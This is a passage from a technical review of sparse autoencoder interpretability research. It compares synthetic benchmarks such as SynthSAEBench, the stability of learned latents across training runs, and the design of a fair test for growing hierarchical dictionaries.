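Synthetic data avoids these problems because the researcher chooses the true features and their parents. Two recent studies, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) and one by Plascencia, did this at very different scales. In Plascencia's study, SAEs reconstructed their data almost perfectly without finding its features.

| | SynthSAEBench | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|
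| True features | 16,384 | 256 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 64 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, with up to three levels below the top | Up to 128 parent–child pairs |
| Features active at once | 34 on average | 4 to 8 on average |
| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 128, 256 or 512 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored SAEs in two main ways. They matched latents to true features one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of their directions. They also treated each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembled and calculated its F1 score. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes with access to the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

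Reconstruction quality did not reliably predict these scores. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but found the features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more of the variance, but their feature scores fell.

Plascencia used a stricter standard, under which an SAE succeeds only if every true feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Training one group of the original 200 SAEs for twice as long made almost no difference. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more with the usual small batches, covering all 165 planned combinations of settings. None recovered every feature, and none merged a parent with its child. A third of them had only 128 latents and so couldn't have recovered 256 features, but even the best combination matched fewer than 5% of features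 on average.

This data is unusually crowded, with as many as one active feature for every 8 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Plascencia also tested only basic SAEs with an L1 penalty. And linking a feature to a parent made it 32 times rarer, so the study can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of rarity.

Neither study scored the links between parents and children, and scores for single features can miss a broken hierarchy. In the absorbed dictionary from the animal example, the "animal" latent has a perfect direction but fires on only 20% of animals, so its F1 score is 0.33. The "bird" latent detects birds perfectly, but its direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to the true one. Checking only F1 would therefore miss the problem with "bird", and checking only direction would miss the problem with "animal".

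A better test of hierarchy would first match latents to true features, then check how often a latent's learned parent matches its true parent. SynthSAEBench has 10,752 parent–child links, but an SAE with 4,096 latents and one parent per latent can represent fewer than half of them. The score should therefore count only links for which the SAE found both features, and the number of such links should be reported separately.

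### How realistic is synthetic data?

SynthSAEBench imitates language models. Its activations are about as long as those in one layer of Pythia-160M, and its features range from common to rare, as words do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark also reproduces patterns seen in real SAEs. For example, the Matryoshka SAE learns better features but reconstructs activations less accurately.

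But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they are related. Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, so there are no curves like the one for calendar years. Each feature has at most one parent, so nothing corresponds to a latent like "Einstein", which has several natural parents. Two children of the same parent also never occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum standard. An SAE that fails on it probably won't work on a language model, but an SAE that succeeds may still fail on one.

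The benchmark may also be too easy for growing methods in particular. A child feature never occurs more often than its parent, and average feature strength varies only from 4 to 5, so the benchmark leaves out the case described earlier, in which a child feature is so strong that the dictionary learns it before its parent.

### Does the same tree appear twice?

If a hierarchy reflects the network, training the SAE again from different random weights should produce a similar one. Individual latents often don't reappear, though. Along with Song and Gerasimov and their colleagues, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for TopK SAEs:

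| Study | Model and dictionary size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | 30% of latents in both of two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 42% in both of two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
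| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, with 64 active | 64% in all three runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, with 256 active | 3% in all three runs |

For all the percentages, two latents count as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the latents' encoder weights to match, which makes their test stricter. Song and colleagues report an average instead of a percentage and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results.

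Runs were less alike with larger dictionaries and looser limits on active latents, and more alike with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of their latents appeared in nearly every run, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) found that putting latents in a strict order can make runs more consistent than ordinary Matryoshka training. Growing a dictionary also imposes an order, so it might have a similar effect.

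Coarse latents probably reappear across training runs more often than fine ones, but the evidence is indirect. Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Lim and colleagues found a much weaker relationship. Given a stable and an unstable latent, picking the one that fires more often identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paulo and Belrose found many latents that fired often but didn't reappear.

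The latents' descriptions provide somewhat more relevant evidence. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 39% of descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a substring (part of a word), compared with 11% for stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or broad groups of meanings, although some detected single words. But the comparison is still between unrelated latents, and none of these studies tests whether parents reappear more often than their own children.

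Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a latent's stability was how close its direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often. Absorption can create such neighbors, since "animal and bird" and "animal and fish" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Fine latents from a large family might therefore be quite stable.

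A whole tree is harder to reproduce than its individual latents. If 42% of latents reappear in a new run, each independently, both ends of a link reappear only about 18% of the time, and the new run might still connect them differently. Stability studies should therefore report how many links recur as well as how many latents.

Comparing whole families of latents across runs may be fairer than matching latents one by one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Two runs could divide "bird" into different subtypes but represent birds in the same part of the space, and one-by-one matching would miss that similarity.

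Reappearing across training runs also doesn't make a latent correct. In the animal example, the absorbed dictionary is sparser than the correct one, so training could arrive at it from every starting point. Stability is more useful for detecting latents that arose by chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the random copy of GPT-2, very few latents reappeared, even though their descriptions could look convincing.

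### What would a fair test of growing look like?

A fair test would compare at least four SAEs with the same final size and L0:

| SAE | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Grown, with new latents placed under chosen parents | The effect of the full method |
| Full size from the start | Whether growing helps at all |
| Matryoshka, with prefixes the same sizes as the growth stages | Whether growing adds anything to nested training |
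| Grown, with new latents placed under random parents | Whether the choice of parent matters |

The first three don't all need a built-in tree. Researchers could ignore the recorded links and find every latent's parent afterwards by the same rule. They could then check separately whether the links recorded during growth are any better than the ones found afterwards.

The SAEs being compared must have the same L0, because a looser limit on active latents lets parents and children fire together more often, and that alone could make a grown SAE look more hierarchical. If the design sets a limit for each level, those limits should match too.

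A grown SAE needs less computation per token while its dictionary is small, so a single comparison with an SAE that starts at full size can't use both equal data and equal computation. With the five equal stages described earlier, the grown SAE could process about 2.8 times as many tokens for the same computation. The test therefore needs one comparison with equal data and another with equal computation.

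Latents added near the end of training could also look unreliable just because they have trained on fewer tokens. In Lim and colleagues' study, among latents that were clearly stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. With saved copies of the full-size SAE, researchers could compare latents after the same number of training tokens.

Each SAE should train from several random seeds, with the same data in the same order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds for each setting. They note that common benchmarks on language models vary enough between runs to hide small improvements, so a single run of each design would be weak evidence about which is better.

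After training, researchers can also test the hierarchy by giving each child a random parent that fires about as often as its learned one, keeping the number of children per parent the same, and recalculating the scores. If the random tree does nearly as well, the learned links mean little. This test resembles the use of random groups of ImageNet classes to measure how much coarse accuracy comes from guessing.

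Zhang and colleagues used a similar control for WordNet families, replacing the real children with children from other families. None of 500 random versions matched either of their two main results, but another measure did no better than chance. Their control kept the size of each family but didn't match word frequency, depth in the tree and similar spelling all at once, and any of these could make real families look special. A test of growing should also use held-out families, as they did.

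Training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, so a first version with five runs of each of the four designs would take roughly six hours, or somewhat more with nested training. Researchers can change the strength of the features, so a second version could make some child features much stronger than their parents.
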